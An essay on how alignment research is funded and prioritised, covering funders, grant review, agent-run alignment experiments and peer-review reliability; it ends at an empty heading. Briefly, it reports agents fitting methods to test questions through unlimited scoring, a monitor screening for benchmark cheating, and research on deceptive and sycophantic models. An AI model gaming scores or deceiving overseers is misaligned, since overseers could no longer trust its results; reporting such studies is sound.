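# How to prioritize alignment research when experiments are cheap

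## Who pays for alignment research and how they choose

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers and users intend, and to find out whether they do. It is part of the wider field of AI safety, which also includes computer security, policy and the training of new researchers. Charitable foundations, governments and the companies that build AI models (the "labs") pay for alignment research. They turn down far more projects than they support, and they mostly judge projects before the research is done.

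### From an idea to a result

Stanford researchers Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on how AI models are trained. Developers train a model by making small, repeated adjustments to billions of numbers inside it until its output scores well, using a rule called an optimiser. Today's optimisers produce strong models, but researchers struggle to predict which of many possible solutions a training run will reach. The result might be a model that does what its makers wanted, or a simpler one that scores well but has learned the wrong aims. Silverstein and a colleague, G. Bruno De Luca, developed an optimiser whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. In principle, researchers could then work out where training is likely to end and make the models they want more likely.

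Testing that idea takes money for salaries and compute, which is processing time on the chips that train and run AI models. The team's funding comes from the Alignment Project, an international fund led by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes the plan. The team will try the optimiser at a meaningful scale, check whether changing one component of the model speeds up training, and then test whether the predictability gives any practical control over what the model becomes. The results can help other researchers decide whether to try the method on larger models or work on something else.

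Applying for funding takes much less time than getting an answer from the research. In its *Request for Proposals* (2025) for technical safety research, Open Philanthropy expected a single project to run for six months to two years. Applicants began with a 300-word submission.

### The payers

Most funders report what they spend on AI safety as a whole, so nobody has a good figure for alignment alone. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from mid-2026, has estimates for the whole field, many of them best guesses from public information. These are the larger entries:

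| Funder | What it is | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Foundation, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025 | $400M | $1B |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to large donors | $60M | $350M |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M |
| Macroscopic Ventures | Swiss nonprofit | $30M | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Organises grant rounds for the investor Jaan Tallinn | $35M | $30M |
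| Lightcone Commons | Platform that several funders share | $0 | $20M |
| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation | $10M | $20M |

Some of this money may be counted twice, because funders also give through one another. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports funding for technical safety, security and field-building of $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025, with more than $1 billion on the way for 2026. The bulletin's higher figure for 2025 is the sum of public grants from two Coefficient funds, which may cover more than these areas. On either count, Coefficient is by far the largest funder, and most of its money comes from two people, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. In 2017, all donors gave about $9 million to AI safety, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Coefficient is also that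 charity's main funder.

Some of the expected growth in funding depends on the share prices of AI companies. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) ties the next wave of money to two stock market listings. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn are already heavily exposed to AI.

The Alignment Project is smaller than the largest of these but deals specifically with alignment. Its first round totalled £27 million, from a coalition of governments, charities and companies that includes Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and recipients could also get compute. UK AISI now says on its web page for *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, though it expects to run other academic grants.

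Labs also pay for alignment research by employing people to do it. Google DeepMind, for example, has its own safety and alignment team. The table omits this spending because labs publish much less about it than foundations do about their grants. Any total for the field that leaves it out is too low.

### Open calls and expert review

The Alignment Project chose its projects the way academic science funders usually do. AISI called for applications and received more than 800, from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Its assessors judged each one on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the capability of the team, and shortlisted 101. Those applicants worked with AISI's staff on their plans, budgets and explanations of how the research would lead to safer AI. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 won funding.

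The expert stage is a form of peer review, in which people who know a field judge the proposals or papers of others in it. But most of the selection happened before these in-depth reviews. The first reading, which was also the shortest, removed about seven in eight applications, while well over half of the shortlisted projects received funding.

Open Philanthropy's own grant evaluators ran its 2025 call for proposals and consulted technical advisers on what to ask for. It expected to spend about $40 million over five months, in grants of $50,000 to $5 million. It aimed to answer each applicant's 300-word summary within two weeks and to decide on a full proposal within about two months. For a small grant, the written plans and a short video call would probably be enough to decide.

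Open Philanthropy did much of its choosing before anyone applied. Its call listed 21 research areas, and it acknowledged that the list leaned towards areas its evaluators already knew. It starred its favourites, such as experiments on whether a model will fake good behaviour during training, and set a high bar for others, including conceptual work on what the risks are and wholly new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems.

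### Grantmakers who look for founders

In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026), who worked at Coefficient for two and a half years, calls waiting for proposals and judging them passive grantmaking. Much of what he describes is active grantmaking, in which a grantmaker decides what the field lacks, writes up a project that would supply it, and looks for someone to run it.

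Coefficient Giving has moved towards headhunting. Muehlhauser, one of its managing directors, explains in the hiring post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that important gaps remained for which no good applications had come in. Headhunting takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications, so Coefficient closed one of its open calls to make room for it. In September 2026 it also launched *Project Tailwind*, a public call for people willing to found new AI safety organisations.

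According to 80,000 Hours, grantmakers in AI safety rely mostly on fairly informal judgement, and use rough calculations less than grantmakers in some other areas of philanthropy. They go by rules of thumb, gut feeling, talks with colleagues and how similar grants turned out. They also ask former co-workers about applicants, because applicants have reason to oversell themselves. They may attach conditions to a grant or fund only part of a plan. One grantmaker described his work as looking for the fact that would let him say no fastest.

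Coefficient now approves grants quickly. A typical grant needs only one person to actively agree besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to start an institute that draws top mathematicians into AI safety.

Its largest AI safety grant so far, worth $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation under Geoffrey Irving that works on alignment theory and rigorous experiments. Of that, $108 million is firm, and the other $52 million depends on how hiring goes and how much compute the group needs. Confirmation came six weeks after the first conversation. Resolution will also use a small part of the money to fund alignment research elsewhere.

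That grant is several times the size of the Alignment Project's whole first round. AISI's reviewers were assessing specific pieces of research, while a foundation that funds an organisation on this scale is relying on the people there to choose good research later.

### Several evaluators, one sum of money

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which uses evaluators' individual judgments, including their disagreements, to calculate grants. For its 2025 round, SFF had each of twelve "recommenders" write down a marginal utility function for each application, a curve that shows how much good the next dollar would do given how many dollars the applicant already has. A recommender might value the first $100,000 for a small research group highly, the next $100,000 half as much, and anything beyond that at nothing. Tallinn drew up similar curves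 for the recommenders to set how far he would defer to each. Software then simulated many ways of delegating the money, and he could adjust the result at the end.

Recommendations in the round totalled $34.33 million. Three recommenders were assigned to look for projects that protect freedom. SFF had expected to give out $2 million to $4 million on their advice, but they accounted for almost $14 million. Recommendations for individual applicants also differed widely. The freedom group recommended $1,561,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an old alignment organisation, while the six recommenders in the main group recommended $46,000 and the three concerned with fairness recommended nothing. These differences may not all reflect disagreement about merit, though.

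 The groups had different aims and budgets, and a recommender has less reason to support an applicant whom somebody else is already paying for.

SFF allows six to eight months for a round, so it offers early payments called "speculation grants" to cover the wait. Receiving one is also the normal way to enter the round.

Lightcone Commons, which opened in 2026, offers a similar method to any donor who gives away $100,000 or more a year, and plans to run a round every three months. According to Lightcone Commons, its builders had already worked on the software behind more than $100 million of grants, most visibly SFF's. Under the method Habryka (2026) describes in *Lightcone Commons*, each funder ranks projects, or evaluators whose advice they would follow, and says how far down the list the money should go. Funders who want the same project share its cost in proportion to their budgets. For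 example, if one funder has $10 million and would support a project up to $100,000, and a second has $5 million and would support it up to $150,000, they split the first $100,000 two to one and the second funder covers the remaining $50,000. In total, the first pays about $67,000 and the second about $83,000.

Habryka also estimates how many hours a donor needs, which few funders do. A donor who already has a trusted evaluator needs two or three hours for a round. Finding an evaluator to trust takes about ten hours, and choosing projects directly takes about fifty. Evaluators earn 2% of the money granted on their advice, so a recommendation that leads to a $50,000 grant earns the evaluator $1,000.

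### Managers inside labs

Managers at a lab decide who works on each project and how much of the company's compute it may use, usually without a grant application from the researcher. They can change these decisions when early results come in. Outsiders know little about their criteria. Managers face the same choice as a foundation, since compute and staff time used for one alignment project are not available for another, or for the company's products.

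Labs also support outside researchers, sometimes with compute instead of cash. Thinking Machines Lab offers up to $50,000 in credits on its Tinker service for safety research on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026).

### How few people decide

Hazell estimated in March 2026 that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. He spent twenty minutes on the estimate and has low confidence in it. Including programme leaders, advisers and people in related roles, he estimated 70 to 90. The staff numbers in the funder bulletin total more than a hundred, but they cover a wider range of jobs.

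He expected this group to direct more than $1 billion in 2026, or between $17 million and $33 million each. Muehlhauser thought that a new grantmaker at Coefficient would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Hazell guessed that he spent a third of his own time on work other than grantmaking. At that rate, someone who works 1,800 hours a year spends 1,200 of them on grants, so moving $30 million in a year means committing $25,000 per hour of grantmaking.

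Hazell regularly saw plausibly fundable proposals rejected or left in a queue because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. He and Muehlhauser were trying to recruit grantmakers, so they had a reason to stress the staff shortage. But Coefficient also closed an open call to free up staff, which suggests the shortage was real.

A commenter on Muehlhauser's post, who has sometimes evaluated grants for SFF, found the staff shortage puzzling because SFF hires people for only a month or two to direct millions of dollars to organisations that seem good and short of money. The commenter argued that if this works, Coefficient could do the same, and if it doesn't, SFF should stop. Muehlhauser replied that some of those organisations were waiting in Coefficient's queue, and that others could use more money but not well enough to meet its funding standard. He added that most of the new staff time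 would go into strategy and headhunting, which need more context than answering applications. That is a fair answer about founding new organisations, but it does less to explain why known and well-regarded groups should wait in a queue.

Even with so few judges, choosing by proposal was reasonable. An expert could read a plan in hours, while carrying it out took months of salaries and a lot of compute, so it made sense to read many plans and test a few. AI agents have changed this for part of the field. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task of many steps by itself, such as writing code, running an experiment and analysing the result. Agents can now run many alignment experiments for less than an expert review costs. How should funders and labs choose research when testing an idea costs less than having an expert review it?

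## What AI agents have made cheap, and what still costs

To test a new optimiser, like the one Silverstein and De Luca developed, someone has to design a fair comparison with existing optimisers, write the code, pay for the chips, interpret the results and check them. Then someone has to get the method working in a model that people use. AI agents have greatly reduced the effort that some of these steps take, but have barely changed others.

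| Part of the work | What it means for a new optimiser | Cost with AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Thinking of a rule worth trying | Much lower if a score can rank the ideas |
| Design | Choosing the models, the comparisons and the score | Lower for the experiments, but not for choosing a good score |
| Coding | Writing and debugging the training program | Much lower |
| Compute | Renting chips for the training runs | About the same per run, and often the largest bill |
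| Analysis | Reading the results and choosing the next run | Much lower |
| Checking | Finding out whether the gain is real and holds elsewhere | Lower for automatic tests, but not for human scrutiny |
| Use | Building the method into a model people rely on | Little sign of a fall |

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published two detailed tests of agents on alignment problems in April and August 2026.

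### A weak teacher for a strong model

People may one day have to supervise AI models that are more capable than they are. A supervisor who can't tell which answers are right will sometimes reward wrong ones, and the model may learn the mistakes. Researchers study a small version of this problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, by replacing the human with a weak AI model. The weak model labels training examples, and a stronger model learns from the labels. Researchers want the stronger model to outperform the weak one by using what it learned in earlier training.

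Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this problem to AI agents. Their weak model had 0.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and their strong model had 4 billion. In the main task, a model had to pick the better of two chat replies. They measured success by the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's score with correct labels − teacher's score)

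Suppose the teacher scores 60%, and the student would reach 80% if it trained on correct labels. If the student reaches 65% with the teacher's labels, the PGR is 0.25. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

Two of the study's researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a best PGR of 0.23. Nine agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, then worked on the problem for five days. Each had its own computing environment and a vague starting direction, and they shared findings and code. The agents reached a PGR of 0.97 after 800 agent-hours. Compute and model use cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

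That comparison favors the agents. They worked many more hours than the two people did, and they invented new methods while the people tuned old ones. They could also submit answers for scoring without limit, which let them fit their methods to the test questions. But their best method also worked on other tasks. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* gives that method's PGR as 0.94 for checking mathematics and 0.47 for checking code, while most of the older methods scored around 0.2. A second method worked on mathematics but failed on code.

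Wen and colleagues then used Anthropic's own training system to try one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a model the company was selling to customers. The method estimates how likely the weak teacher is to be wrong about each example, combines that estimate with the strong model's prediction to correct the labels, and trains on the corrected labels. It raised Sonnet's score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

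The researchers suspect that they elicited Sonnet's preferences poorly. They only asked it for a one-word choice between A and B, and the resulting preferences were too weak to correct many labels. According to Wen and colleagues, the method tested had scored 0.78 in the small experiment, although The Decoder described it as the winning method. Wen and colleagues report no such trial of the method that scored 0.97. One failed transfer is weak evidence about agents' methods in general, but it does mean that the $18,000 bought a result on small models and no improvement to a real product.

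The study worked as well as it did partly because the problem is outcome-gradable, meaning a computer can score progress automatically. Each fine-tuning run also took less than two hours, so an agent could test an idea quickly. The agents did much worse when the team had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance. Many sensible-sounding ideas failed in practice, and agents that had committed to them wasted compute.

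### Fixing ten alignment failures

In their August study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to correct ten known faults in small open-weight models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals).

Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault, starting with other agents' survey of earlier research. An agent would choose a training method, describe it in a short paper, and submit the code to an AI monitor, which rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model. If the monitor approved the method, the agent could train the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, the kind of chip used for most AI training. A separate program scored the result, and the agent posted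 it for the others to see. The agents repeated this process for up to 48 hours.

Each fault had three to five benchmarks. The score on each benchmark was the fraction of the gap to a perfect result that training closed, so a model that improved from 40% to 70% scored one half. The researchers combined these scores with a geometric mean, which is zero if any score is zero, so an agent had to improve the model on every benchmark to score above zero overall.

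For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers chose for further testing kept their advantage on models 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the originals. They also did better in almost all the audits with Petri, a tool that uses one AI model to create situations that might lead another to misbehave. These methods transferred better than those in the April study, although even the larger models were small compared with commercial ones.

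The fixes may have made the models worse at other things. The researchers rejected any method that clearly reduced general ability, but they used so few test questions that a method could lose about 11 points before it failed the check. The blog version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reports that scores for following instructions fell with all ten winning methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points with five of them.

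Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had each written about at least one of the faults. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the ten faults, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The researchers got one attempt each and never saw a result, whereas the agents' figure is the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores and so is partly luck.

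The agents reached similar scores in 30 searches that each began with one of the humans' ideas and 30 in which they chose their own direction. But the agents in both groups had already read the survey of published work, most of it by human researchers. In a single run on sycophancy without that survey, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap instead of 29.4%. So experts' new suggestions added little for agents that had read the survey, and the survey itself probably helped.

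An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while Anthropic paid the human researchers $150 an hour. The $4 excludes the GPU, which is one reason it is so far below the April study's $22. The cost per test is more useful for comparison with expert review. Five agents working for the full 48 hours cost $960 at this rate and produced about 150 methods, or $6.40 per method. Half an hour of GPU time adds a few dollars, bringing the total to about $10. At $150 an hour, that would pay an expert to read a proposal for four minutes.

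That estimate leaves out the work of the people who built the agents' environment and chose the benchmarks. Someone read roughly 25 test examples and 25 model responses for every candidate benchmark before accepting it. This work was part of setting up the search, so it did not increase with each new method the agents tried.

### Empirical, conceptual and direct work

Both studies gave the agents a fixed score to improve. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, divides the field in a way that shows how much this leaves out:

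- **Empirical research** means designing and running experiments once someone has settled what to aim for.
- **Conceptual research** means working out what to aim for, how to get there and how to measure it, through theory and judgement.
- **Direct work** means making a particular AI system more aligned, for example by preparing its training data. Cotton-Barratt compares it to engineering, and empirical research to science.

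He counts designing benchmarks as conceptual work, even though researchers usually do it alongside their experiments and often find it the hardest part. By this division, the agents in the April study did empirical research. People had already done the conceptual part by deciding that a weak model could stand in for a human supervisor and that PGR was the right thing to measure.

Most of the August study was empirical too, but one experiment came close to direct work. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of a somewhat more capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet could create training data but not change the training method. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 sets of data, and the best one, with around 2,400 examples, brought the model to 65% on a Petri audit of the ten faults. The version Anthropic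 released scored 72%. Sonnet optimised for this audit, while Anthropic's training had to deal with many problems the audit does not cover, so the 7-point gap probably understates the difference.

In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues at Meta (2026) tested agents on conceptual work by having an agent running Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 build benchmarks for other research agents. It wrote the tasks and marking rules, watched AI models attempt the tasks, and revised its work over ten rounds. A good benchmark had to be hard for the models and pass quality checks, because broken tasks also produce low scores.

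Working alone, the agent built a benchmark that was too easy to be very useful. Muse Spark itself scored 90 out of 100 on it, and Claude Opus 5 scored 98. The researchers then asked for a benchmark on whether an author's reply to a reviewer resolves the criticism. When a human gave the agent one sentence of direction, Muse Spark scored 84.4 on the finished benchmark. When the agent was given a detailed specification and a selected set of sources, Muse Spark scored 43.5. On another subject, detailed direction lowered Opus 5's score only from 90.7 to 84.4.

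Anthropic found that human ideas did not help, but its agents had a different task. They already had a score and needed a way to raise it, while Meta's agent had to decide what was worth scoring. The evidence from Meta is also weaker. The agent made only one attempt without human direction, on a subject it chose itself, and the detailed instructions came together with the selected sources, so we can't tell which helped more. Li and colleagues expect the need for human direction to change as models improve.

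### When compute becomes the main bill

Anthropic sells the models that did well in its studies, so results from other companies are a useful check. A team from ByteDance and three universities tested agents on post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. Alignment researchers use many of the same techniques. As recently as March 2026, *PostTrainBench* (2026) reported that the best agent averaged 23.2% on post-training, compared with 51.1% for the models' official versions.

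In *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), four agents running Claude Opus 5.5 trained a raw 4-billion-parameter model for 104 hours without human advice. The model's average score on six kinds of task rose from 15.9 to 67.3, while the official version scored 66.5. On a second set of tests, which the agents did not know about, it scored 48.2 and the official version scored 47.9. Two other official versions, which write out their reasoning before answering, still did better. The tests differ from those in *PostTrainBench*, so the scores are not exactly comparable, but agents had clearly improved a great deal in seven months.

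The project cost about $11,800, of which $10,800 was for GPU time and $1,074 was for the agents. The agents spent 15 hours in total on reading, planning and analysis, and 87% of the project waiting for jobs to finish. The team reached a score of about 60 after spending $2,400, but the last six points cost about $8,000 more.

In *ComputeWise*, Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues at Salesforce (2026) describe a case where GPU time made up even more of the cost. They asked Claude Opus 5.5 which of nine optimisers a team should adopt for training a language model. It gave the right answer, using about $2 of model time and $520 of GPU time. The GPUs were simulated by replaying recorded training runs, so $520 is what the time would have cost to rent. Eight of the nine optimisers could be ruled out within half an hour, but the agent ran all nine to the end. This took 19 hours, when a careful schedule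 could have answered the question in four.

Across nine such tasks, agents from several labs spent only 52% of their GPU time on work needed for the answer. Pakhomov and colleagues had picked these tasks because agents wasted time on them, so the useful share is probably higher in ordinary research. A program that made agents plan their runs and stop the pointless ones removed more than 80% of the wasted time. Some of the compute bill therefore comes from poor planning and should fall.

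The costs differ so much largely because of how long each run takes. In Anthropic's August study, a training run took half an hour, and the agent's inference probably cost more than the GPU time. When a run takes several GPUs for hours, the agent is a small part of the total cost, so cheaper agents barely lower it.

### What stays expensive

**Large training runs.** Apart from Anthropic's trials on Sonnet and Opus, all of these experiments used models far smaller than the ones labs sell. Training compute grows roughly in proportion to model size if the amount of data stays the same, so repeating the ByteDance project on a model a hundred times larger would take about $1 million of GPU time, while the agents' bill might still be close to $1,000. A method may also need more work before a lab can use it. Wen and colleagues point out that it has to run efficiently on the lab's hardware and fit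 its existing systems, which benchmark scores don't measure.

**Access to unreleased models.** Chen and colleagues could work on an unfinished version of Opus because they were working with Anthropic. Outsiders mostly have to use open-weight models or finished products. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine the alignment and safeguards of its models in a secure environment on its premises. Other research groups can't get that kind of access just by buying more compute.

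**Long studies.** In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent spent ten weeks designing and testing neural networks. It spent about 90% of that time training them or waiting for GPUs, and a person monitored it for one to two hours a day during active periods. More agents can run more studies in parallel, but they can't make a ten-week training schedule much shorter. Chen and colleagues expect this limit to matter for alignment, because some faults may appear only when a model works on a task for days, and researchers would need many such runs to measure them.

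**Checking by people.** For *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) ran groups of agents on problems in optimisation and physical science, using subscriptions that cost $800 a month. At the providers' pay-per-use prices, the first four weeks would have cost more than $15,000. The agents produced 22 complete paper drafts and many notes, which the two researchers estimate would take them months to review. They had found no major scientific error in the part they had checked. Checking was easier for Wen and colleagues, who could use a score to pick out the few methods worth reading. They spent far less effort understanding their agents' methods than they would have needed to invent them.

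Some of the most important questions in alignment have no automatic test, such as whether the evidence about a new model is good enough to justify releasing it. An agent can quickly produce a long, plausible answer, but a person still has to decide whether to believe it. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that work on such questions will contain systematic errors that nobody notices, whether people or agents do it, and that the agents' errors will be harder to find. Agents with the same training tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement between them is weak evidence. Bowkis and colleagues fear that a lab could become convinced that a dangerous model is safe, even if no agent had tried to deceive anyone.

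A funder can't judge a proposal for this kind of work by spending $10 on a test. It still has to ask experts, and their advice is more useful if different experts would give roughly the same answer.

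## How far reviewers agree about the same proposal

Suppose a funder asks two experts to separately score the same twenty proposals for conceptual work. If both favour roughly the same proposals, the funder can put some trust in either expert's scores. If the scores look unrelated, an applicant's chances depend mostly on which expert's scores the funder happens to use.

### Reliability and its formula

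Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from the proposals and not from the reviewers. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, use a simple model of a score:

score = overall average + quality of the proposal + reviewer's error

"Quality" here means whatever reviewers would settle on if enough of them scored the proposal. "Error" covers everything else, including harsh marking, different expertise and personal taste. If τ² is the variance of quality and σ² is the variance of error, the reliability of a single review is

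r = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

This is also the expected correlation between two reviewers' scores. It is 1 if reviewers always agree and 0 if their scores are unrelated.

Funders usually average several reviews. Averaging k independent reviews divides the error variance by k and leaves the quality variance alone, which leads to the Spearman–Brown formula:

reliability of the average = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If the correlation between two reviewers' scores for the same proposal is r = 0.2, the average of three reviewers' scores has a reliability of 0.6/1.4, or 0.43. Each extra reviewer adds less than the one before, so five reviewers reach 0.56 and it takes sixteen to reach 0.8.

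### Scores at research funders

A reliability of 0.2 is realistic for a single review. *A Multilevel Cross-Classified Modelling Approach to Peer Review of Grant Proposals* (Jayasinghe, Marsh and Bond, 2003) analysed about 10,000 ratings for the Australian Research Council. It found that a single review had a reliability of 0.19 in science and 0.21 in the social sciences and humanities. Reviewers nominated by the applicants gave higher ratings than those the council chose.

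Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) found much the same in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, using 89,284 reviews from four Norwegian funders. Single reviews had reliabilities of 0.18 to 0.29. The funders averaged between three and five reviews per application, which raised reliability to between 0.50 and 0.65. They would need 8 to 14 reviewers to reach 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability.

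Reviewers for the Canadian Institutes of Health Research agreed more. For applications from 2012 to 2014, the first and second reviewers' scores had a reliability of 0.41 overall and 0.33 in applied fields such as health services research.

The lowest figure, an estimated reliability of zero, comes from a simulation of grant review at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A team led by Elizabeth Pier asked 43 reviewers to score 25 real NIH applications. According to UW–Madison, where the team worked, reviewers scoring the same proposal did not agree at all.

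### Comparing only the strong proposals

Erosheva and colleagues wrote their paper partly in reply to that result. NIH had eventually funded all 25 projects, so the sample held few weak proposals. Reliability (r) is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences in quality, so it falls when the proposals are alike, even if the reviewers are just as careful. If the quality variance is 1 and the error variance is 2, r is 0.33. If a funder then removes the weak proposals and the quality variance drops to 0.1, r drops to 0.05.

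They then tested this on two complete pools of applications, 2,076 to NIH and 72 reviewed by the American Institute of Biological Sciences. A single review had a reliability of 0.34 in the NIH pool and 0.37 in the other, and the average of three reviews had a reliability of 0.61 and 0.64. When they kept only about the best-scoring 70% of each pool, the estimated reliability fell to about zero.

The arithmetic is right, but I doubt it explains the whole of Pier's result.

 

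Erosheva and colleagues ranked the proposals by the same scores they then used to measure agreement. Selecting the proposals with the best average scores narrows the spread of those averages, whatever the proposals' real quality, so the estimate of agreement falls faster than it would if someone else had selected them. In Pier's study, NIH's own panels had selected the proposals.

Suppose scores follow a bell curve, a single review has a reliability of 0.34, and a separate panel of three reviewers picks the top 18% of proposals, which is roughly where Erosheva and colleagues place Pier's applications. If new reviewers score only those proposals, the reliability of a single review should still be about 0.21, which is above the 95% confidence interval for Pier's estimate (0 to 0.14). But Pier's sample of 25 applications is small, and Erosheva and colleagues show that with only about three reviews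 per proposal, the usual method can return zero when the true reliability is higher.

A larger study avoids that second problem. Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01 grant proposals?*, had 412 scientists score 48 NIH proposals, with about 26 reviewers for each. NIH had funded half of these at the first attempt. The other half were the early versions of proposals that it turned down and later funded after revision. The average of three reviews had a reliability of only 0.2, or about 0.08 for a single review. Reaching 0.5 would take 12 reviewers.

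These reviewers had less at stake than real ones, and invented names hid the applicants' identities. Real reviewers may agree more partly because they know the same reputations. This objection undermines the claim that review is no better than chance, but not the finding that reviewers agree little about fairly good proposals.

Funders most need help judging the fairly good proposals, since the worst are usually easy to reject. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications*, Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016) checked whether pairs of reviewers put an application on the same side of a hypothetical funding line. The pairs agreed on 81–82% of the poorer applications and 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. Some of this gap is inevitable when few applications clear the line, because two reviewers choosing at random would also agree more often on rejections.

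Erosheva and colleagues point out that reviewers in these systems score each proposal against every application a funder might receive. They might tell strong proposals apart better if they compared them only with each other. A funder could try this on a shortlist, preferably with new reviewers, since people tend to stick to their first scores.

Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU's Seventh Framework Programme for Research*, found very high agreement among expert reviewers, but they measured how close the scores were. Scores can be close even when reliability is low, so this result need not contradict the findings above. Of the four Norwegian funders, the Foundation Dam had the closest scores, typically about half a point from the average on a seven-point scale, but the lowest reliability, because its reviewers gave most applications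 similar marks.

### What panel discussion does

Many funders bring reviewers together to settle their differences. Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *Your comments are meaner than your score*, tested this with four mock NIH panels of 8 to 12 people, which reviewed applications from one pool of 25. Three panel members scored each application in advance. The panel then discussed the better-scoring half of its applications, and everyone gave a final score.

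Pier and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Discussion raised agreement among members of the same panel from 0.09 to 0.67, but agreement between panels fell from 0.23 to −0.05.

The recordings show how this can happen. On NIH's scale, 1 is the best score and 9 the worst. When three reviewers on one panel each announced a final score of 4 for an application, the chair remarked that 4 was a very good score given the concerns they had raised. All three changed their scores to 5. Reviewers on this panel and another had both started from an average of 3.0, and the other panel's reviewers stayed there. A third panel ranked the same application too low to discuss.

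Discussion can still be useful, for example when one reviewer has spotted a mistake the others missed. But a funder can't tell from one panel's consensus whether another panel would have reached the same one. Collecting independent scores before the meeting at least preserves a record of the disagreement. SFF goes further by calculating grants from its recommenders' separate judgements.

### Two committees for the same papers

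NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees and compared their decisions. Grant funders can rarely run this test. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that in 2014 the committees disagreed about 43 of 166 papers. Each committee would have rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

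*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeat of the experiment at the 2021 conference, with 882 papers. The two committees disagreed about 23.0% of them, compared with 35.1% if both had chosen at random. One committee accepted 206 papers and the other 195, including 99 that both accepted. Consistency had barely changed since 2014, although submissions had grown more than fivefold.

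Beygelzimer and colleagues also worked out what would have happened had the conference been stricter or more generous:

| Share of papers accepted | Accepted papers the other committee would reject | The same figure if both chose at random |
|---|---|---|
| 34.4% | 42.7% | 65.6% |
| 22.7% (actual) | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| 16.0% | 63.2% | 84.0% |
| 3.1% (talks and highlighted papers only) | 88.8% | 96.9% |

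At the strictest level, one committee picked 29 papers and the other picked 25, and three papers were on both lists. Choosing papers to highlight may be more subjective than accepting or rejecting them, because it also involves guessing what will interest a broad audience.

Afterwards, the organisers asked senior committee members about the split decisions. In 48% of the answers, they called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45% they thought their own committee was right, and in 7% the other committee. Sometimes one committee had found a serious fault, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed. More reviewers would help with that kind of disagreement, but a borderline paper would still be borderline.

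Cortes and Lawrence estimated that, after correcting for harsh and lenient markers, about half the variance in the 2014 scores came from differences of opinion between reviewers. That would make the reliability of a single review about 0.5. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the averages of two separate sets of three reviews should then correlate at 0.75. The committees' averages correlated at 0.55, which implies a reliability of about 0.29 for a single review. Discussion within each committee may account for the difference, as it did in Pier's panels. At 0.29, reviews of finished machine-learning papers are about as reliable as reviews of grant proposals.

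### Training and extra reviewers

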